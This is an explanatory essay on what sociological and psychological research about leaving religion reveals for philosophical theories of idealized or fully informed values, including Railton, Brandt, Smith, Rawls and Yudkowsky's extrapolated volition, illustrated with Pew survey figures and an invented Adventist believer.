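# What research on religious deconversion shows about idealized reflection on values

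## Leaving a religion and the question it raises about values

Deconversion is the loss or leaving of a religion. Sociologists have studied it since the 1960s, later joined by psychologists, mostly to understand religion, but it also bears on a question in ethics. Suppose a devout woman wants to pray every morning, raise her children in the church and leave it part of her estate. If she learned more about the history of its scriptures, she would give up her faith and want none of these things. Are her real values the ones she holds now, or the ones she would hold then? Anyone who has to act for her, such as a trustee or a grown child planning her funeral, needs some answer.

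Several philosophers hold that what is good for a person, or what the person really values, is what they would want after learning the relevant facts and reflecting well. This view depends on assumptions about how people change, such as that facts and arguments influence them, and that when they give up a mistaken belief, they also lose the wants that rested on it. Researchers can test such assumptions, at least in part, by studying people who have left a religion, one of the few large groups suited to this purpose.

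### What counts as deconversion

Much of the psychological research works with a definition from the University of Bielefeld in Germany. Streib and Keller (2004), in *The Variety of Deconversion Experiences*, began with a list by John Barbour, who had read the published autobiographies of theologians, philosophers and other writers who lost their faith. Barbour found four things that kept recurring in them: doubt, moral criticism, emotional suffering and a break with the community. Streib and Keller compared his list with an older scheme of the dimensions of religion, noticed that it had no place for religious experience, and added one. Their five criteria are:

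- loss of religious experience, as when a person no longer finds meaning in the religion or no longer senses God;
- intellectual doubt, denial or disagreement with specific beliefs;
- moral criticism, which can mean rejecting particular rules or judging by a new moral standard;
- emotional suffering, such as the loss of support and of a sense of safety;
- disaffiliation from the community, which may go no further than staying away from meetings or may end in a formal resignation.

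In the handbook chapter *Deconversion*, Streib (2012) calls this definition "polythetic", which usually means that a case must have enough of the listed features but doesn't need any particular one. He wants to keep researchers from equating deconversion with ending a membership, which would make little sense for a religion like Islam that has no formal membership. Streib and Keller set no minimum number of criteria, so borderline cases require judgement.

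A Catholic who stops attending church because her parish has closed, and who prays at home as she did before, meets at most one of the five criteria, and it would be odd to say that she has deconverted. If she stays away because she has come to think the bishops' conduct wrong, and she grieves for the parish she has lost, she meets three of the five, although her belief in God is intact. Streib calls this a privatizing exit, where the person leaves the organization but keeps their private faith. His team interviewed 99 people in Germany and the United States who had left a religious group, and 24 of them had left in this way.

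A man who doubts the creed and feels nothing during worship, but still attends every Sunday with his wife, is harder to classify. Streib and Keller discuss similar people, who disagree with part of what their group teaches and settle into a niche at its edge. They suggest reading this as partial deconversion or as preparation for a later exit. In some countries he would be quite ordinary. In a chapter of the *Handbook of Leaving Religion* (2020, edited by Enstedt, Larsson and Mantsinen), Isabella Kasselstrand describes Scandinavians who do not believe in God but identify with the national church and turn to it for life's ceremonies. Using a 2008 international survey, Streib put the share of atheists inside religious organizations at 10.6% in Germany and 1.4% in the United States.

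A Methodist who joins a stricter, fundamentalist congregation has broken with a community, rejected some of its teaching and probably found its morals lax. This move is a deconversion by the five criteria, and it is also a conversion, which is what most people would call it. Streib calls it an oppositional exit, and 8 of his 99 interviewees had made one. The case matters for the question about values because people who make this move will often report having learned something too. Anyone who treats deconversion as movement toward better information has to explain why the Methodist's move is different, or accept that informed people may move in opposite directions.

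Moral criticism is one of the criteria for deconversion, so if a researcher finds that deconverts hold different moral views from those who stayed, the result follows partly from the definition. It would be more informative to study what happens to values that played no part in the leaving. Chen and Streib, in *Characteristics, predictors and outcomes of religious deconversion*, re-examined the criteria on survey data from Germany and the United States and generally confirmed them, which eases the worry that a list drawn from the memoirs of professional writers would fit ordinary people badly.

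### Disaffiliation, switching, apostasy and secularization

Disaffiliation means ceasing to identify with or belong to a religious group, whatever one still believes. It is much easier to count than deconversion, and one often happens without the other. In the 2008 survey, 11.4% of American adults had belonged to a religion before adolescence and belonged to none as adults. By Streib's calculation, 3.7% of American adults had made what he calls a secular exit, in which the person also stops believing in God and identifies as neither religious nor spiritual. That is about a third of the Americans who left, compared with about two thirds in Germany (9.4% of adults out of 14.0%).

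Pollsters use "switching" for any difference between the religion a person grew up in and the one they have now. A Catholic who becomes a Buddhist or nothing in particular has switched, and so has a child of atheists who becomes a Catholic. "Apostasy" is the oldest of these terms and the most loaded, because religious groups have long used it as an insult. It comes from Greek words for standing away from something. Some scholars use it only for people who leave and then join in public criticism of their old religion, while others apply it to any exit.

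Secularization is a decline in religious belief, practice and membership across a whole society. It can happen without a single deconversion, through generational replacement, in which devout old people die and less devout young people take their place. A single survey can't show whether a society is secularizing. Pew Research Center's *Around the World, Many People Are Leaving Their Childhood Religions* points out that young adults may be less religious than their grandparents because the country is changing, or because people grow more religious as they age. Following birth cohorts through a series of surveys helps separate these explanations. *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults* (Cooperman, 2026) reports no clear evidence that any American cohort has become more religious in recent years. That gives the ageing explanation little support, though an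 opposite trend across the country could be masking an effect of ageing.

### How many people leave

The best recent figures for the United States come from a survey of 36,908 adults that Pew Research Center, a polling organization, carried out in 2023 and 2024. *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) reports that 35% of adults have left the religion of their childhood, 56% still identify with it, and 9% grew up without a religion and still have none. The 35% includes 20% who grew up in a religion and now have none, 10% who moved to a different religion, and 3% who grew up with no religion and have since taken one up. The remaining point or two comes from rounding and from people who answered only one of the two questions. Since 86% of adults grew up in some religion, roughly one in three of those raised in a religion has left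 it.

These numbers depend heavily on which moves the pollster counts as a change of religion. Alper and colleagues treat Protestants and Catholics as separate religions but ignore moves between Protestant denominations, so the Methodist who joined a stricter Protestant church would not appear among the 35%. When Pew merges all the branches of Christianity, the figure from the same survey falls to 28%. In an earlier Pew study that Streib discusses, the figure was 29% without moves between Protestant denominations and 44% with them. The believer who stopped attending and the unbeliever who still attends would probably both name their childhood religion and count as having stayed.

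Elsewhere, the share of adults who no longer identify with their childhood religion varies widely. It is half in South Korea and 36% in the Netherlands, but 5% or less in India, Israel, Nigeria and Thailand. Pew Research Center's *Globally, 1 in 10 adults under 55 have left their childhood religion* reports that, across 117 countries, 10% of adults under 55 who grew up in a religion have left it. Most people worldwide who switch end up with no religion.

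### Three kinds of evidence

Most of what researchers know about deconversion comes from interviews and one-off surveys in which people who have left a religion recall what happened. For example, in *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents*, Grupa and Zarzycka (2025) talked for an hour or more with five teenagers who had left the Church between ten and thirty-five months earlier, and learned a good deal about their fear of hell and of what others would think. Only such accounts can show how leaving feels to the person doing it. But they are weak evidence about causes, because people revise their memories of the past to fit their present.

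*Recollections of Childhood Religious Identity and Behavior* (Hayward, Maselko and Meador, 2012) provides direct evidence of that revision. It used a study that asked the same adults about their childhood religion two or three times, about ten years apart. Over time, participants' accounts of their religious identity as children drifted toward their adult identity, while their accounts of what they had done as children changed less. Pew's data may be affected by the same drift. Among Americans who recall a mostly positive experience of religion in childhood, 84% have kept that religion, compared with 24% of those who recall a negative one. This gap could mean that bad experiences drive people out, but Alper and colleagues caution that those who leave may instead come to remember their upbringing more negatively.

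Errors in memory are easiest to see where records from the time exist, as in research on childhood maltreatment. *Agreement Between Prospective and Retrospective Measures of Childhood Maltreatment*, an analysis of 16 studies with 25,471 participants, found that more than half of the people with maltreatment on record did not report it later, and more than half of those who did report it had no matching record. These figures do not carry over directly to religion, because it is a less painful subject and because embarrassment or fear of consequences may explain part of the mismatch. They are still a reason to prefer evidence that researchers gathered at the time.

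Repeated surveys of the same people can show which changes came first. Chen and Streib compared measurements of 502 participants from about eight years before a report of deconversion with others from about eight years after. In their data, high openness to experience, a personality trait that involves curiosity and a liking for the unfamiliar, came before deconversion, so it cannot merely be a product of having left. This order doesn't prove that openness causes deconversion. A student who moves to a big city may become more open and less devout because of the move, without either change causing the other. Kasselstrand adds that where unbelief carries a stigma, people may exaggerate their religious involvement and then answer more candidly years later, when the stigma has faded, so that surveys record a change that didn't happen.

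Only experiments deal directly with the problem of cause. The researcher randomly assigns people to read, say, an argument against the existence of God or a passage on a neutral subject, then measures belief in both groups. Random assignment makes the groups roughly similar in other respects, so if their beliefs differ by more than chance would explain, the argument caused the difference. But no one can randomly assign people to lose their faith or their friends, and an experimenter who measures belief twenty minutes after people read a text learns little about a process that may take years.

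### Effect sizes and odds ratios

Streib's team gave a personality questionnaire to people who had left religious groups and to people who were still in them. On openness to experience, the 66 American deconverts averaged 46.91 points and the 658 members averaged 38.63, a difference of 8.28. Dividing that difference by the typical spread of individual scores, about 6.2 points in both groups, gives an effect size of roughly 1.3 standard deviations. Psychologists by convention call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one, so this is very large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average deconvert was more open than about nine in ten of those who had stayed. The German effect size was about 0.8. The American result comes from a small group of deconverts that does not represent leavers in general.

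An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. According to Alper and colleagues, 82% of Americans from highly religious homes have kept their childhood religion, so their odds of staying are 82 to 18, or about 4.6. Among those from the least religious homes, 47% have kept it, so the odds are 47 to 53, or about 0.9. Dividing 4.6 by 0.9 gives an odds ratio of about 5, where 1 would mean no difference. People from highly religious homes are only about 1.7 times as likely to stay (82% divided by 47%), not five times as likely. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio always makes the difference between groups look larger than the percentages do.

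### Deconversion as a test case

Deconversion is a useful case for studying how people's values respond to new information. It is common enough to study in large samples, and researchers have been measuring it for decades. It also involves values as well as beliefs, because a religion joins claims about what is true (that God exists, that a text records God's words) to demands about sex, food, money and the care of the dying. If correcting a belief does change the desires that depended on it, deconversion is a natural place to look for that change.

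But nobody in these studies is fully informed. People who leave a religion have typically learned some facts and arguments from whatever sources were at hand, often while moving house or changing friends. Researchers do not usually check whether what they learned is true, and no survey can settle whether God exists. A philosopher who believes that a fully informed person would be devout can accept every figure above and think that the people who left were mistaken. The evidence is therefore far more useful for understanding how people change than for determining where ideal reflection would end.

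The other limitation is whom researchers have studied. The Bielefeld work covers Germany and the United States, and Kasselstrand notes that most of the accessible survey data rest on Western and mainly Christian ideas of what being religious involves. In *Leaving Religion*, a review of the field, Streib (2021) still called for researchers to take account of cultural and religious differences. In Pew's data for 117 countries, about 17% of adults under 55 who grew up Christian have left their religion, compared with 1% of those who grew up Muslim or Hindu. Algeria, Brunei, Egypt and Malaysia have laws that penalize leaving Islam for another religion, and many Indian states restrict conversion. Under such laws, a low figure may reflect conviction, fear, or reluctance to tell an interviewer the truth.

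## Theories of what people would value if fully informed

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, considered defining a person's good as whatever they would desire if they could foresee and adequately imagine all the consequences of every course open to them. Philosophers have since produced many versions of this idea. Its appeal is easiest to see when someone has a fact wrong. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfill his request without helping him, since in an ordinary sense he wants box B.

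Seven theories that cover whole ways of living share an interest in idealized values, meaning what a person would value after some improvement in their knowledge, reasoning and reflection. They don't all define the same thing. Peter Railton's is the plainest example of a full-information account, which defines a person's good, or their reasons, by what they would want if fully informed. Roderick Firth analyses the word "right", John Rawls describes how people can justify moral principles, and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a goal for a superintelligent AI.

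The theories differ in how the person becomes informed. Some authors stipulate that the person has true beliefs, some imagine the person being shown facts vividly and repeatedly, and others imagine the person working through arguments. This choice largely determines which findings about real people could count against a theory.

### Stipulating true beliefs

The philosopher Kawall considers Firth's 1952 article "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" perhaps the best-known explicit defence of ideal observer theory. Firth argues that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with a feeling of moral approval. The observer knows every non-ethical fact and can picture all these facts, and the consequences of every possible act, as vividly as if they were in view. The observer also has no stake in any particular person or thing, feels no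 jealousy or hatred toward particular people, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth excludes ethical facts from the observer's knowledge because it would be circular to define "right" by the reactions of someone who already knew what was right.

Firth's ideal observer is fully informed by definition. No such observer has to exist, and nobody becomes one by studying, so his theory doesn't depend on whether real people listen to evidence. Ideal observers must react alike, however, because he defines rightness by what *any* of them would feel, without reference to the speaker or the speaker's culture. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) uses this definition to explain how communities can genuinely disagree. If one community condemns work on the Sabbath and another permits it, both are making claims about the same observers, and at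 most one of them is right.

In Railton's theory, from his 1986 articles "Moral Realism" and "Facts and Values", what is good for a person is what an improved version of that person would want them to want, if the improved version were about to be in their position. The improved version has complete knowledge of themselves and their surroundings, has unlimited powers of imagination, and makes no mistakes in working out how to get what they want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves milk because it reminds him of home. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, his improved self, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

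Railton asks what the improved self would advise, rather than what it would want for itself, because the two can differ. Someone who knew everything would not want an encyclopedia, but might well want their ignorant self to buy one. He also limits what can count as a person's good, writing that a conception of it would be "intolerably alienated" if it might fail in any way to engage that person.

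Michael Smith came to his theory through a puzzle about motivation, which he sets out in his paper for the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). A moral judgement seems to express a belief, and someone who makes one normally has some motive to act on it. But motives involve desires, and a belief about how things are doesn't bring any desire with it. Smith responds with a dispositional theory, which analyses value as a disposition to take a favourable attitude toward something under suitable conditions. On this theory, to believe that an act is right is to believe something about what one would want under those conditions, which would explain why a matching desire usually accompanies the belief. Smith allows that people in despair or exhaustion can see what is good and not want it, but he counts that as a failure of rationality.

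In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argues that a person has a reason to do something in given circumstances if their fully rational self would want them to do it there. Being fully rational means having no false beliefs, having all the relevant true ones, and deliberating correctly, which includes making one's desires fit together into a more unified whole. Like Railton, Smith stipulates that the idealized person has true beliefs, but he also requires them to deliberate. He goes much further than Railton in claiming that reasons are not relative to the person, so all fully rational agents would come to want the same things for the same circumstances, whatever they wanted to begin with. If they would not, then nobody has reasons of this kind. Smith had already allowed for this outcome in 1989, noting that a dispositional theorist could accept the analysis and still hold that no moral judgement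 is true.

### Presenting facts vividly

Richard Brandt favoured an ideal observer theory in his early work, but in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) he proposed a different approach, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy". In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett warns that the name is misleading, because Brandt kept only the parts of real therapies that confront people with facts and logic.

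The procedure applies to intrinsic desires, which are those a person would still have after putting out of mind everything the desired thing might lead to. The person calls up the relevant information repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. The desire is irrational if it fades and rational if it persists. Any new desire that the procedure creates is also rational. Brandt drew the mechanism from the psychology of conditioning. For example, a boy who comes to fear all dogs after one bites him may weaken that fear years later by repeatedly picturing how seldom dogs bite. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter in a book by the philosopher Adrian Piper, describes the procedure as an attempt to modify peculiar associations formed in childhood.

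Brandt restricts what may influence the person during reflection. The person may use only available information, by which he means the accepted science of the person's day, whatever publicly accessible evidence justifies, and the principles of logic. He excludes the prestige of other people, evaluative language, reward and punishment, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, because each could introduce someone's values along with the facts. He expected reflection to weaken some kinds of desire: those that depend on false beliefs, are artificially instilled by a culture, generalize from an untypical case, or have been exaggerated by early deprivation.

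However, a desire that does not change passes the test. Sennett quotes Brandt's remark that some desires, "so firmly learned at an early age", may resist everything and therefore qualify as rational. Piper reports in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that Brandt later confirmed that a desire is irrational only to the extent that the repetitions would diminish it. Sennett considers this a serious mistake because it counts an alcoholic's cravings as rational even when he has lost his job and family. The treatment of desires learned early also matters for religion, much of which people learn as small children.

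David Lewis also relied on imagination, but not on repetition or the psychology of learning. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, a reprint of his symposium paper) holds, in short, that a thing is a value exactly when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis then has to say what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. For him, to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't desires to smoke without valuing it. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing that a human being can have. Someone who has no idea what living without law, custom or loyalty would be like may admire such a life, but his admiration counts for little until he has imagined it thoroughly.

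Lewis lets "we" refer to different groups. A speaker can first claim that everyone would value something and, if that turns out to be false, claim only that people like the speaker would. Values may then differ between populations, which Smith's theory rules out.

### Working through arguments

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls starts from considered judgements, the moral convictions a person holds confidently when calm and with nothing to gain. The person looks for principles that would account for these judgements, revising either the principles or the judgements where they conflict, until they fit. Rawls calls the result reflective equilibrium. It is narrow if the person has only made their original convictions fit together, and wide if they have also considered rival moral conceptions and the philosophical arguments for them, which may change their outlook radically. Rawls did not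 assume that everyone would reach the same equilibrium or that a person would stay in one, since further examination can upset it.

Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition combines stipulated knowledge with further thought. It is what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. When a correspondent asked how anyone could work this out, he described an AI with a detailed model of each person's mind. The AI adds knowledge to the model, has the modeled person think for a year, or sees what their opinion becomes after fifty more years of growing up. The first method stipulates knowledge, while the other two are closer to Rawls's approach. In a later blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky borrowed Rawls's term and wrote of superposing the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species.

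The AI would then act only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree strongly enough. Yudkowsky names three problems that can arise in the extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when small accidents would lead the same person to quite different wishes. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. At a short distance, they would readily agree after hearing the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible. He thought that a distant volition should count more toward blocking an action than toward requiring one.

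If researchers found that devout people who read the best historical scholarship on their scriptures never changed their minds, Rawls would have to accept that reflection leaves believers roughly where they were, or show that these readers had not reflected properly. Railton could ignore the result, because the adviser in his theory has the facts whether or not the actual person would ever accept them. But Railton and others who stipulate true beliefs cannot ignore evidence about what happens to a person's wants once her beliefs have changed.

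### One believer under three theories

Hannah is an invented Seventh-day Adventist. She gives a tenth of her income to her church, rests from sunset on Friday to sunset on Saturday, tries to forgive people who have wronged her, and wants her two children to share her faith. The example assumes that there is no God and that her scriptures are a purely human work.

Brandt would first have Hannah separate what she wants for its own sake from what she wants only as a means to something else. She wants to give away exactly a tenth of her income only to obey God, so that desire will go when the belief does. But after forty years of Saturdays, she likes the quiet and the long family meal for their own sake. She now has to picture, vividly and many times, how people came to write the books of the Bible and what else she might do with fifty-two free days a year, without a pastor's disapproval or a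 former member's encouragement. If she still likes the rest, the liking is rational, although it began with a mistake. By Brandt's definition, a dread of working on Saturday that she acquired at the age of five is also rational if it persists.

Her wish to forgive may grow stronger as she pictures what she has lost through her grudges. Whether her hopes for the children survive depends on why she has them. A fear for their salvation should fade with the belief, but a wish to have them near her, with friends and habits she recognizes, may not. Hannah can learn a good deal from public evidence about who wrote her scriptures and when, but believers and atheists dispute whether such evidence shows that there is no God. If it does not, she could finish the whole procedure with all four desires intact.

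Railton's adviser, Hannah-Plus, has no such gap in her knowledge. She knows that there is no God, and she probably has no interest herself in tithing or the Sabbath. Railton asks what she would want Hannah to want, given Hannah's actual circumstances. She knows that nearly all of Hannah's friends are in the congregation, that they looked after her when her husband was ill, and that she has no other community within reach. She might well want Hannah to go on keeping the Sabbath and forgiving people, to give somewhat less, and to care more about whether her children are happy than about what they believe. So a fully informed atheist could advise her actual self to stay in the church. If Adventist teaching were true, Hannah-Plus would presumably endorse all four desires and want the neighbours to have them too.

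On Yudkowsky's theory, Hannah's wish to tithe disappears as soon as she knows more, but this result is at a medium distance from the actual Hannah, because it would take years of argument to persuade her. She may also refuse to consider that her scriptures could be wrong or to discuss what should happen if they are, yet be indignant if she learned that she had given the money away for nothing. Yudkowsky describes a man with the same conflicting attitudes about the diamond and the boxes, and calls his volition muddled.

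This theory supports forgiveness more strongly than the other two do. Hannah wishes she forgave more, and extrapolating the person she wishes she were would strengthen that wish. Other people's wishes can also reinforce it. In Yudkowsky's example, the wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other cancel out, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, reinforce each other. Hannah's hope for her children competes with whatever the children want and with the hopes of parents in every other religion, so an AI that acted only on coherent wishes would not act on her hope.

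### Believers in the theorists' own examples

Yudkowsky tests his theory on religious believers more than once. In a later example, Fred belongs to a people who believe in "celestial beings of pure energy", and he hopes to become one and be free of hatred. He also wants to kill a man called Steve, and tells himself that this is to protect others, when he actually hates Steve. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish to be free of hatred deepens over the years, even after Fred realizes that the celestial beings are a myth, and concludes from this that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. The example is invented, so it is not evidence about what happens to real people's values, but it shows that Yudkowsky did not expect every value to disappear with the belief that first supported it.

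Yudkowsky also imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are humble enough to fear their own mistakes. One of them asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew doing the same work. He would not follow the Qur'an if they told him to, so they need advice he could accept. Yudkowsky thinks they would arrive at his own proposal, which is to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity. They would accept it because they believe that people who knew more would come to accept Islam. Yudkowsky raises the possibility that everyone will "end up as atheists", and says he would rather the programmers did not learn this beforehand, in case they were tempted to meddle. Both sides can therefore accept the same procedure while expecting opposite results, and at least one of them would be dismayed by the outcome.

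Smith used the example of religious believers to defend his claim about convergence. In "Realism", an introductory essay from 1991, he considered the objection that some moral disagreements seem permanent. He replied that one side has often taken its moral opinions from a religious authority instead of reasoning freely with others, so the disagreement casts no doubt on what free and rational debate would achieve. Smith assumes, without giving evidence, that believers who did reason freely would move toward the people who now disagree with them. This assumption needs support from psychology and history.

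Rawls discusses Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, as someone who subordinated everything to a single end. Loyola held that people should prefer health to sickness, or riches to poverty, only so far as this serves God. Rawls concedes that such a life breaks no principle of rational choice, but says it still strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad. He does not ask whether Loyola would still have lived this way with fuller information.

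### Six assumptions

None of these authors lists his theory's assumptions about how people change, so the following six are reconstructed from what the theories require.

- *Responsiveness*: relevant facts and good arguments change a person's attitudes when the person meets them. Without it, Hannah could read and picture everything that Brandt or Rawls might put before her and be no different afterwards.
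- *Independence*: the outcome of reflection does not depend on things irrelevant to the question, such as who one's friends are. Brandt's ban on prestige and reward is an attempt to secure it.
- *Stability*: reflection settles and does not keep reversing. If Hannah would lose her faith after one year of thought, regain it after three and lose it again after ten, there would be no single thing that she would want on reflection.
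- *Transfer*: correcting a factual belief also changes the values that rested on it. It holds for Hannah's tithe and fails for her dread of working on Saturday.
- *Agreement*: different starting points, or different orders of learning, lead to the same values. Smith needs this of all rational agents. A theory about one person's good needs only that the order in which she learned things would not matter.
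- *Authority*: the person as they now are has reason to accept what the idealized person wants. Otherwise Hannah could grant that Hannah-Plus would want something else for her, and ask why she should care.

The table shows which assumptions each theory needs. "Yes" means the theory gives no answer, or loses much of its point, if the assumption is false. "No" means the author defined the theory so that the problem doesn't arise, or never made the claim. The agreement column refers to agreement between different people.

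| Theory | Responsiveness | Independence | Stability | Transfer | Agreement | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cognitive psychotherapy | Yes, to facts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Informed adviser | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Imaginative acquaintance | Yes, to imagining | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Fully rational agents | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
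| Wide reflective equilibrium | Yes, to argument | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Extrapolated volition | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Some of these entries are debatable. Smith stipulates that the fully rational agent deliberates correctly, so his definition does not require real people to respond to argument. But he expects convergence partly because moral argument tends to produce agreement in practice, which does require real people to respond to it. Brandt's definition would hold up even if no desire ever responded to facts, since all desires would then be rational, but nobody could use it to criticize a desire. Lewis does not need transfer because he has people imagine a thing and see whether they value it, whatever they believe about the actual world. Hannah can imagine a life of worship thoroughly without first deciding whether God exists.

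Independence is hard to apply to Railton because Hannah's friends are relevant to his question, as part of the circumstances her adviser has to consider. They would be irrelevant if they had shaped the adviser's own wishes in a way the facts could not explain. Yudkowsky deliberately includes social influence as part of growing up together, and he deals with accidents by measuring spread instead of assuming there is none. He says that different possible future versions of Fred would probably write different AIs.

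The theories differ most sharply over what follows if people would still disagree when fully informed. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this non-convergence a recurring problem for dispositional theories, which define a value as whatever would draw a certain response from us. Theorists have to account for cases where something would draw that response from only some of us. Lewis can reply that values are relative to a population. Smith would have to conclude that there are no reasons of the kind he described. Yudkowsky says that an AI should do nothing if it finds nothing coherent in what humanity wants.

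Later critics, among them Connie Rosati, David Sobel, David Enoch and Joe Carlsmith, have most strongly challenged the assumption that these idealized values have authority, and Yudkowsky gives up much of it. He writes that the extrapolated volition of humanity has "no moral authority" and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He still wants an AI to act on it, which is hard to justify unless people now have some reason to accept the result. He sets a much stricter rule for people helping each other. A friend should not extrapolate past the point where the other person would readily agree, because people are bad at such guesses and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. By that rule, Hannah's son should give her the Adventist funeral she asked for, even if he is sure she would not have wanted it had she known what he knows.

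## The reasons people give for leaving

One simple way to learn whether facts and arguments change people's religion is to ask those who left why they did. In May 2025, Alper and colleagues asked this in a Pew survey of 8,937 American adults. People who had left their childhood religion rated twelve possible reasons on a five-point scale from extremely important to not at all important. Of these people, 46% said they left because they stopped believing the religion's teachings and rated that reason extremely or very important. By the same measure, 38% cited the religion not being important in their life, 38% gradually drifting away, 34% unhappiness with its teachings on social and political issues, and 32% scandals involving clergy or other leaders. The figures overlap because people could rate several reasons highly.

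Loss of belief heads the list, but more than half of the leavers did not rate it highly, and the next two answers hardly describe a decision. Someone can drift out of a religion without weighing anything for or against it. *Turning toward or away from God*, a study of religious devotion during the COVID-19 pandemic, suggests how. Of 90 participants who said they had become less devout, 62 mentioned missing worship, usually because they could not attend services. One felt less inclined to "attend" a Mass that was only on television. Becoming less devout is a smaller step than leaving, and a pandemic is an unusual interruption, but the explanation these people gave involves no objection to the faith.

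### Leaving for another religion or for none

About two thirds of the leavers in Pew's data now have no religion, so the totals mostly reflect their answers. Loss of belief was an important reason for 51% of them. People who had joined another religion most often said that they felt called to a new faith (48%) or that their old religion did not meet their spiritual needs (45%). The best comparison is among former Catholics, because they all left the same church. The table shows the percentage of each group who called a reason extremely or very important.

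| Reason for leaving | All leavers with no religion now | Former Catholics with no religion now | Former Catholics, now Protestant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped believing the teachings | 51 | 52 | 34 |
| Not important in my life | 44 | 45 | 20 |
| Gradually drifted away | 42 | 41 | 24 |
| Social and political teachings | 38 | 42 | 26 |
| Scandals involving leaders | 34 | 44 | 30 |
| Treatment of women | 29 | 33 | 17 |
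| Religion out of date | 25 | 32 | 18 |
| Spiritual needs not met | 23 | 26 | 52 |
| Not satisfied with congregation | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Called to a new faith | 5 | 4 | 49 |
| Moved to a new community | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| Married someone of another religion | 2 | 1 | 16 |

Catholics who became Protestants were almost bound to cite being called to a new faith more often than people without a religion, who have no new faith to be called to. The difference in unmet spiritual needs is more informative, because either group could have cited them, and the converts did so twice as often. The converts also mentioned marriage and moving house far more often. When Alper and colleagues asked them why they are Protestant today, 79% said that belief in the religion's teachings was an important reason, although only 34% had given disbelief as a reason for leaving Catholicism. Perhaps they never rejected much,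 since Catholics and Protestants share much of their doctrine. Or they may have switched for other reasons and come to believe the new teachings afterwards.

Disbelief in the teachings is also much more common than disbelief in God. Pew separately asked people without a religion why they have none. Among those who grew up Protestant, 81% said an important reason was that they can be moral without religion, and 67% said the same of questioning a lot of religious teachings. Only 36% called not believing in God or a higher power an important reason, and about half called it unimportant. Many people who say they stopped believing may therefore mean that they gave up a church's particular claims.

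### Accounts in people's own words

A list of twelve reasons can't show how one led to another, so researchers turn to longer accounts. In *Explaining deconversion from Christianity*, Wright, Giovanelli and colleagues (2011) analysed fifty accounts that former Christians had posted in an online community for people who had left the faith. The writers often described intellectual and theological problems, a feeling that God had failed them, and frustration with other Christians. Some had prayed for help in a bad time and received none. Others had taken a doubt to a friend or pastor, got a trite answer, and doubted more.

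The intellectual problems in these accounts were often moral ones too. Writers who brought up hell, for instance, objected that it was unjust for God to condemn people who had never had a chance to hear Christian teaching. This is an argument about what is true, but it would trouble only a reader who already had convictions about fairness. Coding it as just "intellectual" or just "moral" therefore leaves out part of the objection.

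Few of the writers credited non-Christians with drawing them away. Wright and colleagues describe the accounts as mostly about "push" factors, meaning things that drove the writer out, with little about the attractions of life elsewhere. The writers also tended to explain their leaving by things outside themselves. This may partly reflect how people like to present themselves, since being driven out by a church sounds better than leaving for one's own convenience.

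In *How Do Religious People Become Atheists?*, Perez and Vallières (2019) analyzed 30 testimonies from former clergy and six interviews with atheists found through an advocacy group. They sorted the material into three closely linked categories: "reason and enquiry" (intellectual reasons), "criticism and discontent" (moral judgements of religion), and "personal development" (overcoming personal problems). Former clergy have usually studied theology and spent years explaining their faith in public, so they are probably more inclined than most leavers to describe their leaving as an inquiry.

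In *Understanding Deconversion*, Murphy (2026) interviewed 20 former Jehovah's Witnesses in the UK and found a similar mixture of reasons, though their background was very different. Intellectual doubts, social experiences and conflicts over identity had accumulated until they left, and none of these alone was enough to explain why.

Students rate the behavior of religious people above problems with religious beliefs as a reason for doubt. *Hypocrisy and intolerance drive religious doubt among college students* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a survey by the psychologist Julie Exline and her colleagues, in which 3,953 undergraduates at three American campuses rated twenty reasons for religious doubt. The two highest were the hypocrisy of religious people and intolerance toward gay and lesbian people. Unfair suffering also ranked high, though most of the other top reasons were social grievances.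 Highly religious students were more likely than the rest to struggle with the afterlife or with evolution. The survey measured doubt, and many of these students had not left a religion, so it cannot show which doubts lead people to leave.

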